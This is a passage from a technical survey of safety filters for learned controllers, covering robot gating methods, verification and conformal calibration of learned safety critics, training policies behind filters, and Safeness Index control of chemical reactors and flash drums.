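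The first test used a point mass that behaves like the cart with a wall at each end of the track and has the same ±2 m/s² acceleration limits. Every state the critic accepted at ε = 0 was inside the true recoverable set, which is known exactly for this plant. The second test used a simulated car driving at 1.2 m/s towards a goal, with a forbidden circle on the shortest route. A search over settings gave ε = 67.38. The table shows averages over ten training runs, with 100 test episodes each.

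| Controller | Average return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive training | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Task policy with the filter | 7.1 | 100% |
| Training with an automatically adjusted penalty | 2.8 | 100% |
| Training with a large fixed penalty | −2.1 | 100% |

Among the methods with no violations, the filter had the highest return, though this was about 85% lower than the return without it. The researchers also tested the filter on four policies that had not been trained with it, including one that acted at random. With the filter, three never violated a constraint and the fourth was safe in 98.8% of episodes.

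The silicone limb was a harder test. The researchers trained the critic in a simulator built from recorded movements. The simulator's typical error was about 15 degrees, half the 30-degree limit they wanted to enforce. With ε raised to 90, the filter kept the real limb within the limit during a scripted sequence of movements that would otherwise have exceeded it. Sue and colleagues call the filter very conservative at this setting, and warn that a filter trained without regard to the task can cause a deadlock when safety and the task conflict.

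### Agile But Safe

*Agile But Safe* uses a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. An agile policy drives the robot towards a goal as fast as it can, a recovery policy takes over in dangerous moments, and a learned value determines which policy is in control. All the networks were trained in simulation.

The value describes whether the agile policy will reach its goal without a collision:

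V(s) = max{ ζ(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } }

Here ζ is positive in a collision, l is zero or negative once the robot is within half a metre of the goal, and s′ is the next state under the agile policy. V is zero or negative exactly when the run will succeed, so in this system a high value means danger. The researchers trained a network to estimate V from 200,000 simulated runs. Its inputs are the robot's velocity and turning rate, the goal's position, and the distances to obstacles in eleven directions. Another network estimates those distances from the camera's depth image.

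At each step the gate proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate V for the current state.
2. If it is below −0.05, leave the agile policy in control.
3. Otherwise, search for a velocity and turning rate that would bring the estimate below −0.05 while moving the robot as close to the goal as possible.
4. Let the recovery policy steer the robot towards that motion.

V lies between −1 and 1, so −0.05 is a small margin for learning errors. In simulation, the researchers placed eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 metres and ran 10,000 episodes for each of three trained versions.

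| Controller | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy with gate and recovery | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| One policy trained with a safety constraint | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

The gate turned most of the collisions into runs that never reached the goal, which is usually preferable. How the researchers labelled collisions mattered a great deal. They raised ζ gradually over the last ten steps before each impact, and when they marked only the impact itself, collisions rose from 5.7% to 14.7%. The threshold mattered much less. Moving it from −0.001 to −0.1 lowered the collision rate only from 5.0% to 4.3%. Most of the remaining collisions therefore probably came from states where a slightly larger margin doesn't help, either because the network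 misjudged them badly or because the recovery policy could not save the robot.

On the real robot, the system succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at each of three sites, and the agile policy reached 3.1 m/s. At one indoor site, a dim corridor, the only collision happened because the camera network did not detect an object. The value network had trained only with stationary obstacles. The robot still dodged people and a moving stroller, but He, Zhang and colleagues caution that it may collide with anything that moves faster than the recovery policy can.

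The design in *Agile But Safe* gives up one of the main benefits of a gate. V describes only one agile policy, so engineers must retrain V whenever they retrain that policy. Sue and colleagues' filter removes this dependence by learning a value that applies to any policy. Neither system has a safety guarantee when its network is inexact, and later research has concentrated on providing one.

### Why a small average error is not enough

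A network can be accurate on average and still make large errors in the states where safety depends on its accuracy. Suppose engineers train a network to estimate the cart's h and test it on 10,000 states. In 9,900 of them, the network overestimates h by 2 cm. In the other 100, where the cart is fast and close to the wall, it overestimates h by 60 cm. The average error is under 3 cm, but when the cart is 3.5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, the true h is −0.5 m and the network's estimate is +0.1 m. The gate would leave the policy in control, although even full braking from that moment would end in a collision at 1.4 m/s.

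Such errors are more dangerous when the policy is trained to collect reward. If driving fast near the wall earns reward whenever the gate permits it, training pushes the policy towards the states that the gate wrongly approves. Wrongly rejecting safe states does not compensate for this, because the policy learns to avoid those states. Sue and colleagues applied their filter only during testing, so their results do not measure this effect.

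Choosing among many actions has a similar effect within a single step. Suppose that all 20 actions available in some state are unsafe, with a true value of −0.2, and that the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each action has only about a 2% chance of scoring above zero, but the chance that at least one does is 37%. When that happens, replacing the proposed action with the highest-scoring one selects an unsafe action that the critic scores as safe. The search in *Agile But Safe* is vulnerable to the same problem because it adjusts the robot's motion until the network's output looks safe. Researchers use much the same technique to find inputs that cause a network to make errors.

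### Verifying the network

One remedy is to prove that the network has no such errors. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) verifies a learned value function V, where negative values mean safe, against two conditions. Every state with V ≤ 0 must satisfy the constraints, and a fixed backup controller must take the system from every such state to another state with V ≤ 0. A network that meets both conditions is a certificate for that backup controller.

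The proof is possible because each unit in the network outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network's output is made up of flat pieces joined at their edges. A solver can show that no state on any piece breaks either condition, which covers every state in the region without testing each one. The 64 hidden units can be on or off in 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion, so the solver has to rule out most of them in large groups. The work can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

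Earlier work alternated between searching for violations, retraining the network on them and running the solver. The search started from individual states and looked nearby, so the method could miss violations elsewhere and run the computationally intensive solver too soon. Clement and colleagues instead sample the whole state space, use decision trees to find regions where the conditions fail, and retrain on states drawn from those regions. The table compares the two methods' results, averaged over three training runs. The certified share is the proportion the certificate accepts out of all states the backup controller can handle in simulation.

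| System | State variables | Certified share: local search | Certified share: regions | Total time: local search | Total time: regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 4 min | 2 min |
| Wheeled robot | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 97 min | 21 min |
| Model racing car | 4 | none in 150 min | 61.6% | none in 150 min | 29 min |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 139 min | 33 min |
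| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 133 min | 29 min |

Half an hour for six variables is far less than the 90 years estimated earlier for a grid. However, these certificates cover only states that one backup controller can handle, while a grid computation covers the states that the best possible actions could handle. For the pole on a cart, the certificate also rejects more than half of the states that the backup controller could handle. A legged robot also has far more than six variables.

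To check the second condition, the solver also needs the next state, which it gets from another neural network trained to imitate the plant under the backup controller. The safety proof assumes that this network matches the plant exactly throughout the certified set. Clement and colleagues suggest covering any difference with an extra margin, but they do not include one in the verification. If the network predicts a next state just inside the set and the real plant ends up just outside it, the proof no longer applies.

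In tests, the racing car's certificate served as a gate around a conventional path-following controller. In five runs in a realistic simulator, with sensor errors and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, the path follower alone collided every time, the backup controller alone collided four times, and the gated car never collided. The gate overrode the path follower in 58% of steps on average. The safety proof depends on the backup controller, so that controller's collisions suggest that conditions in the simulator went beyond the verified model, which assumes a corridor of constant width. The gate also braked whenever the predicted state fell outside the certified set. The certificate does not cover this braking, which may account for part of the success. A physical model car then drove around six obstacles on an unfamiliar track without hitting any.

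### Calibrating the threshold

Conformal prediction measures how large the network's errors usually are. Engineers collect calibration states whose true value they can establish, for instance by simulation, and rank them by how far the network overestimates safety. If a new state comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking. With 99 calibration states, the chance that the new error exceeds the 95th smallest is therefore at most 5%. If the 95th smallest is 0.3 m, the gate should switch when the estimated h falls to 0.3 m instead of zero. The method works for any network and doesn't require a model of the plant.

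*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies this idea to learned Hamilton-Jacobi values in two stages. The first adjusts the switching threshold to allow for the network's errors. The second verifies the safety of the complete system with the new threshold. This second stage is needed because switching earlier changes which states the plant visits, so the calibration data no longer represent them. The paper also studies ensembles, in which several networks evaluate the same state, with different rules for combining their outputs into a decision to switch. It leaves open how to train the networks on data from many thresholds, which would make them less sensitive to the adjustment.

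A 95% guarantee holds on average across states, so it can miss the worst errors. In the example with 10,000 test states, 99% of the errors were 2 cm, so calibration at the 95% level would set a margin of 2 cm. The cart at 3.5 m and 4 m/s would still pass, because its estimate of +0.1 m exceeds that margin. Calibrating at 99.9% would reject this state, but it takes at least 999 calibration states, and the resulting 60 cm margin would apply everywhere. Calibrating separately on fast, close states would limit the larger margin to those states, but engineers would need to know already where the network is weak.

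*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) drops the assumption that the distribution stays the same. Its method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering, adjusts the switching criterion as the plant runs. A simplified version for the cart would widen the margin by 19 cm after every error that exceeds it and narrow it by 1 cm after every other step. The margin then stays level only if errors exceed it on about one step in 20. Rules of this kind limit the average rate of such errors over time, even when conditions change, but not the chance of one at any given step, and a single error at the wrong moment is enough to cause a failure of the cart. The method also requires checking afterwards whether each estimate was correct, which is difficult if the gate's intervention prevented the predicted outcome.

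If engineers have an accurate model with few variables, verification can rule out the rare errors that calibration may miss. For a camera-guided robot with dozens of variables, calibration may be the only method available, and the gate then needs a fallback that can handle occasional failures of the safety measure.

### Gating when part of the state is hidden

In automated insulin delivery, the gate has incomplete information. A sensor measures glucose but doesn't detect when the patient last ate, and insulin takes effect only after a delay. The standard method maintains a probability for every possible hidden state and plans over all of them, which requires a good model and a lot of computation. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to predict the near-term risk of each possible action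 from a summary of the last 24 minutes.

The controller chooses a dose every three minutes:

1. Predict a risk between 0 and 1 for every available dose.
2. Admit the doses whose risk is at most 0.25.
3. Among these, choose the one with the highest expected reward.
4. If no dose qualifies, choose the one with the lowest predicted risk.

Five critics estimate the reward for each dose, and the controller scores the dose with a weighted average of their highest and lowest estimates, giving the lowest more weight as the risk rises. If the estimates range from 4 to 10 for a dose with a risk of 0.15, the dose scores 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 4 = 9.1.

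When no dose meets the risk limit, the gate chooses the lowest-risk dose, even though its risk may be well above the limit. Giving no insulin also has consequences, so the gate has no equivalent of braking to a standstill. Nothing shows that the lowest-risk dose will bring the patient back to safety, so it is a weaker fallback than a controller with a certified region.

The researchers tested the method for 14 simulated days on ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents. With the gate, adults spent 82.0% of the time in the target range, compared with 77.3% under an ordinary learned policy and 74.4% under a planner that tracked the hidden state. But they also spent 4.2% of the time (about an hour a day) below 70 mg/dL, compared with 2.2% (about half an hour) under the ordinary policy, and low readings are more immediately dangerous than high ones. Adolescents did better with the gate on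 both measures. Results varied widely between patients, so ten per group are too few to settle either comparison. In a simulated navigation task, the gate reduced violations without eliminating them. It cut the average safety cost from 110 to 37 and roughly halved the reward.

Liu and colleagues report that the predicted risk was on the same side of the 0.25 limit as the risk computed afterwards in 98.1% of steps, with an average signed error of 0.0001. The same formula produced both risks, so this comparison tests the prediction of glucose, not whether the formula reflects medical danger. The predicted risk exceeded the limit in 47.6% of steps and the later one in 49.3%, which implies that the network underestimated the risk in more than nine out of ten disagreements. With 480 decisions a day, the network would wrongly place the risk within the gate's limit between eight and nine times daily.

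## Training the policy with the gate in place

Engineers can add a gate after training the policy, train the policy with the gate and keep the gate in operation, or train with the gate and then remove it. A correct gate keeps the plant safe whatever the policy has learned, but training determines how well the gated plant performs and what happens if someone switches the gate off.

### Adding the gate after training

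Suppose a policy trained without a gate has learned the fastest way to drive the cart up to the wall, which is to accelerate fully until h reaches zero and then brake fully. Engineers then add a barrier filter with γ = 1. The filter never lets h reach zero, so the policy never brakes. It proposes full acceleration at every step, and near the wall the filter corrects every proposal. The cart stays safe, but the filter is controlling it at combinations of speed and distance that the policy seldom encountered in training. If the gate instead switches to a fallback controller, control may chatter between the policy and the fallback.

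Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, measured the drawbacks of adding a gate only after training, using a simulated game between two four-legged robots. The attacker must reach a line before time runs out, and the defender tries to stop it. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. The gate uses a safety critic trained against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. The gate searches for an acceptable action close to the proposed one and uses a learned fallback if it finds none. The researchers trained four policies with common methods of discouraging violations, then tested each with and without the gate.

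| How the policy was trained | Games won: no gate | Games won: gate added | Games without a violation: no gate | Games without a violation: gate added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |

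A fifth policy, trained and tested with the gate, won 77.5% of its games and avoided violations in 87.9%. Three of the other four won less often when the gate was added. The exception had committed a violation in more than half of its games without the gate, so it had the most to gain. Wu and colleagues attribute the declines to policies repeatedly proposing actions that the gate blocks. Results for some of the ungated policies varied widely between training runs, so the size of the declines is uncertain.

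### Why a good gate need not cost performance

Many researchers expected training behind a gate to limit what a policy could achieve. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it does not if the gate is perfect, which they define by two properties:

1. Whatever the policy proposes, the gate applies an action that is certain to leave the plant in the largest recoverable set.
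2. If the proposed action already does this, the gate leaves it unchanged.

The proof treats the gate as part of the plant. Write φ(s, a) for the action the gate applies in state s when the policy proposes a. The best value V that a policy can achieve behind the gate then satisfies

V(s) = max over all proposals a of { reward for φ(s, a) + discounted V of the next state }

The first property means that φ produces only safe actions, and the second means that it can produce all of them. Searching over all proposals is therefore the same as searching over the safe actions. For example, if the cart may only brake or coast in some state, the gate turns a proposal to accelerate into one of those two actions. This makes the equation identical to the one for the best policy that never violates safety. Discounting ensures that the equation has only one solution, so the two best values are equal. A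 policy within ε of the best value behind the gate is also within ε of the best safe policy's value, provided it still runs behind the same gate after training.

This argument holds whether the gate corrects an unsafe action or replaces it, but its conclusion depends on how much the gate permits. With a stricter gate, the same reasoning gives only the best policy among those the gate would allow. For example, the filter with γ = 1 makes a cart cruising at 3 m/s brake from 5.25 m, although 2.25 m would be enough, and training cannot shorten that distance.

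The theorem also assumes that every training run starts in the recoverable set, that rewards are bounded, and that the plant, the reward and the gate do not change. It covers only long-run behavior and gives no rate of learning. The learning algorithm must converge on ordinary problems of this type and still explore enough with the gate in place. Convergence proofs cover cases such as learning a table of values, so testing is needed to show whether a large neural network gets close to the optimum.

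Oh and colleagues ran such a test in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal among four pillars, or follow a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. One gate used a learned value function. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback, and passed the action only if the robot could come to a stop. Over five training runs per task, the simulating gate allowed no violations. The value-function gate allowed some, but fewer than occurred with either of two ungated training methods.

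Neither gate reduced final performance. On the goal task, both gated policies scored about the same as an ungated one. On the circle task, the policy behind the simulating gate learned faster and scored higher than all the others, probably because speeding up there leads straight into the wall and the gate cut those attempts short. These gates only approximate the perfect one, so the results are consistent with the theorem but don't test it directly. The violation counts also leave out the gate's own training, which normally involves violations because the gate has to learn to recognize failure. The researchers trained the fallback and its value function for 2 million simulated steps, 20 times the number used for the goal task.

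Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to games between two players. If both players have perfect gates and neither can do better by changing strategy behind its gate, then neither can do better by switching to any other safe policy. The result does not cover an opponent willing to break the safety rules. They also tested a real robot against a human, with ten trials in each role. The policy trained behind the gate reached the line in seven trials and defended it in seven, while the best alternative succeeded in five and six, respectively. The alternatives ran without the gate, so these trials do not separate the benefit of having a gate from that of training with one.

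### What happens when the gate is removed

A policy trained behind a gate may never learn to avoid danger. At 4 m from an obstacle and a speed of 3 m/s, the filter with γ = 1 replaces every proposed acceleration above −0.83 m/s² with −0.83 m/s². Proposing full acceleration therefore produces the same motion and reward as proposing the right amount of braking, so training does not favor either. Without the gate, full acceleration would make a collision unavoidable after 0.27 seconds.

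In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) trained a policy behind a barrier filter to drive a wheeled robot past a single obstacle to a goal. The robot reached the goal from every starting point with the filter on, but drove through the obstacle when the filter was off. The policy's critic estimated high future reward for positions inside the obstacle, where the filter had never let the robot go.

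The researchers also tried fading the filter out. The robot executed a weighted mixture of the filter's action and the policy's, and the filter's share shrank to zero over 5 million training steps. The policy first learned to reach the goal and later to avoid the obstacle, and it kept both skills without the filter. The robot can collide during training as the filter fades, so the method is suitable only for simulation.

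Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, keep the filter at full strength during training but change the reward, so that proposing an unsafe action has a cost even though the filter corrects it. The added term is

min(ḣ + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v_proposed − v_applied‖²/σ²) − 1

where v is the robot's velocity, α is a constant that plays the role of γ, and ḣ is the rate of change the proposed velocity would cause. Suppose a robot has h = 0.5 m, α is 1 per second, and the policy proposes driving straight at an obstacle at 0.8 m/s. The filter allows 0.5 m/s. The first part of the term is −0.3 because the proposal misses the barrier condition by that much. The rest is also about −0.3 for σ = 0.5, because the filter had to change the velocity by 0.3 m/s. In their navigation task the sum has a weight of 100, giving a penalty of 60, while a full-speed step towards the goal earns 20.

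Yang and colleagues trained four versions to move a point robot across a field of random obstacles, then tested them in 1,000 new environments.

| Training | Reached the goal with the filter | Reached the goal without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When tested without the filter, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had never had one. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Adding the filter to it raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 environments. The filter contributed more when random disturbances of about 20% of top speed acted on the robot. The policy trained with both then scored 91.7% without the filter, compared with 87.6% for the reward alone. The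 filter also prevented collisions during training, which the reward cannot do. Guerrier and colleagues had no success with a reward of this kind, possibly because theirs applied only close to the obstacle and the robot otherwise earned nothing until it reached the goal.

Yang and colleagues then used the combined method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran the trained policy without a run-time gate. The robot walked around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high, on which a policy trained without the method caught its feet and stumbled. These were demonstrations, so they don't provide a failure rate. The stairs show a good reason for leaving out the gate, which would have to compute the barrier function h while the robot climbs. On stairs, h is the distance from the moving foot to the next riser. This distance is available exactly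 in simulation, but the real robot climbed without any sensor that could detect the stairs, so it could not compute h.

### Training behind a recoverability gate

Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, trained a policy behind a gate that checks whether the robot could still stop, and kept the gate at deployment. A four-legged robot crosses a field of obstacles, and ten times a second its policy proposes a velocity and a turning rate. The gate predicts how the robot would come to rest and checks its clearance from 120 laser-scanner points at 20 moments over the next four seconds. With the checks on the present and final states, this makes 2,760 conditions. The gate merges them into a single smooth minimum,

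−(1/κ) ln Σ e^(−κc)

where c stands for each condition's margin. The result never exceeds the smallest margin, so if it is zero or positive, every condition holds. With κ = 50 it is at most ln(2,760)/50 ≈ 0.16 too low, which for an obstacle straight ahead costs less than 5 cm of clearance. The gate then has one constraint to satisfy, and a formula gives the correction.

Training also accounts for how the gate changes each action. Suppose the cart can move sideways as well as forwards, and the gate is limiting its acceleration towards the wall. A small change in the proposed forward acceleration then has no effect on the executed action, but a change in the sideways acceleration does. Cinun and Hu pass this information to the policy through the exact derivative of the gate's formula. For comparison, they trained a version that treats every change in the proposal as a change in the executed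 action. They also trained versions with and without a small penalty for triggering the gate.

All the policies then faced unfamiliar obstacle layouts, while the robot's dynamics stayed the same. The policies in the first four rows of the table use the same gate, so the differences in their results come from training.

| Training | More obstacles | Narrower passages | New shapes, tighter gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
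| Exact derivative, penalty | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| Exact derivative, no penalty | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% |
| Approximate derivative, penalty | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |
| Approximate derivative, no penalty | 76.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| No gate in training or testing | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |

The penalty raised success in every layout with the approximate derivative, but lowered it in the two harder layouts with the exact one. In *CBF-RL*, a similar term made the policy usable without its filter. A designer who keeps the gate and trains with its exact derivative may therefore do better without the penalty, though the two experiments used different robots and tasks.

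The low scores also point to a problem with the gate. With the approximate derivative and the penalty, 93.8% of runs in the hardest layout ended in a collision or a fall, and none ran out of time. If the gate's guarantee had held, the robot would have stayed safe under any policy, though it might have got stuck. Cinun and Hu's proof applies to a simplified model that moves exactly as commanded among the obstacles in the current scan. It leaves out errors in leg movements, hidden obstacles, and what happens between the gate's updates and between the 20 moments it checks.

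On a real robot, the version with the exact derivative and the penalty completed 22 of 30 runs in one layout and 23 of 30 in another, compared with 19 and 5, respectively, for the best competing methods. Training with the gate took 31% less experience to reach 90% success than training without one. Gates that checked only the current state made learning slightly slower than no gate, so the benefit seems to come from the stopping test.

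### A policy that no longer triggers its gate

As training proceeds, a policy may trigger its gate less and less. In the fading experiment of Guerrier and colleagues, interventions fell almost to zero. This does not show that the gate is unnecessary, because the intervention count covers only the states that the policy visited, whereas a certificate covers every state in a set. If the cart has approached the wall a thousand times from 10 m without an intervention, those runs are little evidence of what the policy would do 4 m from the wall at 3 m/s. The gate also kept the plant away from the most dangerous states during training, so the policy has the least experience with them.

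The gate still reduces failures after the policy has been trained with it. When Yang and colleagues switched off the filter of their best policy, failures rose from 1.0% to 7.3%. On SAFTER's training layouts, they rose from 0.3% to 4.9%. Certifying the policy itself would require proving that its action meets the barrier condition in every state of the certified set. This requires the kind of network verification described earlier, which has so far handled only systems with a few state variables, and engineers would have to repeat it after every round of training.

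Keeping the gate often adds little computing time. SAFTER's gate takes about 2.5 milliseconds per decision on a desktop graphics processor, and the robot makes a decision every 100 milliseconds. When a robot cannot run its gate, as with the humanoid on stairs, engineers have to assess its policy as ungated, however safe the training was.

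## Gates in chemical plants and other continuous processes

A gate in a chemical plant usually has more time to check an action than a gate on a robot, but it has fewer safe states to fall back on. A cart can brake to a standstill, whereas a reactor full of hot liquid keeps releasing heat after its feed valves close, and stopping it carries its own risks. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) points out that accidents concentrate in the start-up and shutdown periods. A gate that shut the plant down after every doubtful action could therefore add to the danger.

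### The layers already in place

Plants have several layers of control and protection, and a gate has to fit among them. Basic control loops each hold one measurement, such as a tank's level, near its set point by adjusting a valve. Above them, many plants run model predictive control, which works like the predictive safety filter described earlier but chooses its own actions instead of correcting another controller's. If the process drifts out of its normal range, alarms alert an operator. If the operator cannot correct it, the interlocks of the emergency shutdown system stop the plant. Relief valves open mechanically when the pressure gets too high.

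An interlock or relief valve typically responds to one measurement at one point, but a hazard can begin in another unit. Garcia (2021), in *Two Case Studies on the Operational Safety of Chemical Processes*, simulated part of an ammonia plant in which one reactor converts carbon monoxide to carbon dioxide and a later one, the methanator, removes the remaining carbon monoxide through a reaction that releases heat. When the first reactor's catalyst lost 90% of its activity over five minutes, the temperature at the methanator's outlet rose by more than 80 °C, which a gate monitoring only the first reactor would have missed.

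Slow dynamics leave time for computation. In the reactor example below, actions are 36 seconds apart. But the effects of a bad action may take hours to appear, so a gate has to predict much further ahead.

### Building the Safeness Index

Albalawi, Durand and Christofides introduced the Safeness Index, S, in 2017 to give the controller a single measure that covers several variables and must stay below a threshold. Engineers can derive its formula from a physical model or a systematic hazard analysis, according to *Safeness Index-Based Economic Model Predictive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Wu, Durand and Christofides, 2018).

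Garcia's other case study shows how this works. A flash drum is a vessel that separates a mixture into vapour and liquid by letting its pressure drop. This one normally operates at 25 °C and 10 bar, and its index is

S = 1000·(ΔT/25)² + 3000·(ΔP/10)²

where ΔT and ΔP are the amounts by which temperature and pressure exceed their normal values. A value below normal counts as zero. Pressure has the larger weight because Garcia considers it the greater hazard.

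The threshold is based on the relief valve, which opens at 10.5 bar. At that pressure and normal temperature, S = 3000 × 0.05² = 7.5. Garcia set the threshold at 6 to allow for errors in the model and for the time between control actions. The gap between 6 and 7.5 corresponds to only 0.05 bar, since S reaches 6 at 10.45 bar.

The value of S also depends on the temperature units. At normal pressure, a temperature rise of 1.9 °C brings S to 6. If the designer had divided by the normal temperature in kelvin (298 instead of 25) and kept the same weights, S would reach 6 only after a rise of 23 °C. An engineer who reviews an index should therefore convert its threshold back into temperatures and pressures.

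*Dynamic Risk-based Process Design and Operational Optimization via Multi-Parametric Programming* (Ali, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses a different measure, risk, which is a fault probability multiplied by a severity. For a variable z standard deviations above its normal value, the probability is Φ(z − 3), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the severity is 100^((z − 3)/z). The risk is 0.5 at three standard deviations, about 2.7 at four and about 10 at six. The probability is 0.5 at three standard deviations by definition, so it does not estimate how often a fault occurs there. This index also needs a threshold, which the paper takes from past incidents.

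### Adding the index to model predictive control

The controller that Albalawi, Durand and Christofides designed maximizes profit subject to limits on S. It also uses a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the plant is from its normal operating point. Engineers must already have a simpler controller that lowers V from every state with V ≤ ρ. A smaller limit, ρₑ, leaves room for disturbances. At each sampling time, the controller works as follows:

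1. Measure the state and calculate S and V.
2. If S is at or below its threshold and V is below ρₑ, plan the most profitable actions for which the model predicts that both will stay there.
3. If either is too high, choose an action that lowers V at least as fast as the simpler controller would.
4. Apply the first action, then repeat at the next sampling time.

Step 3 brings the plant back to the region where S is below the threshold. Suppose the simpler controller guarantees V̇ ≤ −κV for some positive constant κ. Then V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt). If the normal operating point has S below the threshold, so do all states close enough to it, which means that there is some level c such that every state with V ≤ c is acceptable. The plant reaches that level within

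(1/κ)·ln(V(0)/c)

If V starts at 300, c is 100 and κ is 2 per hour, V falls to c in at most 33 minutes. The guarantee also holds under disturbances too weak to stop V from falling to c.

The proof does not ensure that S falls throughout the return. The region where S is acceptable can be irregular, so S may rise temporarily even as the plant moves closer to its operating point. The proof also does not ensure that the plant stays in the region after returning. Wu, Durand and Christofides note that this is guaranteed only if S has a special form related to V.

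Step 2 can also fail because no available action keeps S below the threshold. The drum's index includes pressure but not how fast the pressure is rising. At 10.44 bar, S is still below 6, but if the pressure is rising quickly, even turning off the heat may not keep S below 6. Using distance alone for the cart has the same problem. The threshold on S defines a safe set, but the controller also needs a recoverable set, made up of the states from which available actions can keep S below the threshold.

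Computing time is also a problem in large plants, where a single optimization for the whole plant may take longer than the sampling period allows (Albalawi, *Safe Model Predictive Control Formulations Ensuring Process Operational Safety*). *Distributed Safeness Index-Based Predictive Control for Enhanced Process Operational Safety* (2017) divides the work among several controllers and recommends that one of them handle all the inputs that most affect S. It proves that the plant still returns below the threshold.

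### A reactor worked through

Wu, Durand and Christofides solved the problem of the missing safe action by replacing the constraint on S with two Lyapunov functions, and tested the method on a simulated reactor. The reactor holds 1 m³ of liquid in which substance A turns into product B and releases heat. It normally runs at 438 K with 1.22 kmol/m³ of A. The controller can change the concentration of A in the feed and the heat that a jacket around the vessel supplies or removes.

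The process is hazardous because the reaction releases heat and speeds up as it gets hotter. Its rate is proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the activation energy and R is the gas constant. At a fixed concentration, a rise from 438 to 448 K speeds up the reaction by 36%. The faster reaction would heat the liquid by another 245 K per hour, and the cool feed would offset only 50 K per hour of that. The temperature therefore keeps climbing until the reaction uses up enough of A or the jacket removes the heat.

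Each Lyapunov function defines an ellipse on a graph of concentration against temperature:

- V₁ ≤ 368 marks the states from which the simpler controller can stabilize the reactor. This ellipse extends 76 K above and below the normal temperature.
- V₂ ≤ 8,100 excludes the states in which the Safeness Index is too high. This ellipse extends only about 41 K either way.

The simpler controller lowers both functions, so it can keep the reactor inside the overlap. This makes the overlap a recoverable set, unlike the region defined by S alone.

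The simulated disturbances have no upper bound, so no controller can guarantee that the reactor stays within its limits. The designers therefore set tighter inner limits at which the controller must start lowering V₁ or V₂. They ran 500 one-hour simulations for each setting, but do not separately state the number of runs for the last row.

| Inner limit on V₁, as a share of 368 | Inner limit on V₂, as a share of 8,100 | Runs that stayed in the safe region |
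|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99% | 14.0% |
| 95% | 99% | 63.1% |
| 92% | 99% | 82.0% |
| 92% | 92% | 85.8% |
| 87% | 84% | 97.4% |

Tightening the limit on V₁ from 98% to 92% made far more difference than tightening the limit on V₂. Production is highest at the edge of the first ellipse, so the controller kept driving the reactor there, and disturbances pushed it out. Rewarding a learned policy for production would also favor operating at that edge.

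Even 97.4% is low for continuous operation. If every hour carried the same independent risk, the reactor would have only a 53% chance of staying in the region for a full day. Leaving the region is not in itself an accident, because alarms, interlocks and relief valves remain, but Wu, Durand and Christofides say that an actual plant would probably need a higher figure.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the simulated result. If V₁ starts at 320 and its average value does not rise, it can reach 368 in at most 320/368 = 87% of cases, so the chance of staying below 368 is at least 13%. The corresponding figure for V₂ is 16%. Under the theorem, the product of the two, about 2%, is the lower bound on the chance of staying within both limits for a single 36-second period that starts at both inner limits. The bound holds for any disturbance that fits the assumptions, but it is too loose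 for setting limits, so the designers had to rely on simulation.

With the last setting, the reactor made 24.3 kmol of B in an hour, 81% more than the 13.4 kmol it makes in steady operation. The normal feed supplies only 20 kmol of A per hour, so part of the increase must have come from feeding in more raw material.

### Coordinating with the relief valve

A controller that acts before the relief valve opens can avoid releasing vapour, and one that accounts for the valve can help when it does open. Garcia tested this on the flash drum by partly closing the vapour outlet valve. The controller could change only the heating, normally 87.6 kW. It updated its action every half second, with a five-second prediction horizon.

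Garcia added a penalty to the optimization that makes the controller react before S reaches its threshold. For each predicted step the penalty is

90·e^(−1.6y), where y is at most 6 − S

It is about 0.006 when S is 0, 18 when S is 5, and 992 when S is 7.5. If S is already above the threshold, the controller may plan with negative values of y, so the optimization still has a solution when no action can lower S immediately.

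| Vapour valve closes from 50% to | Safeness Index | Heating | Relief valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Stays below 6 | Reduced | Stays shut |
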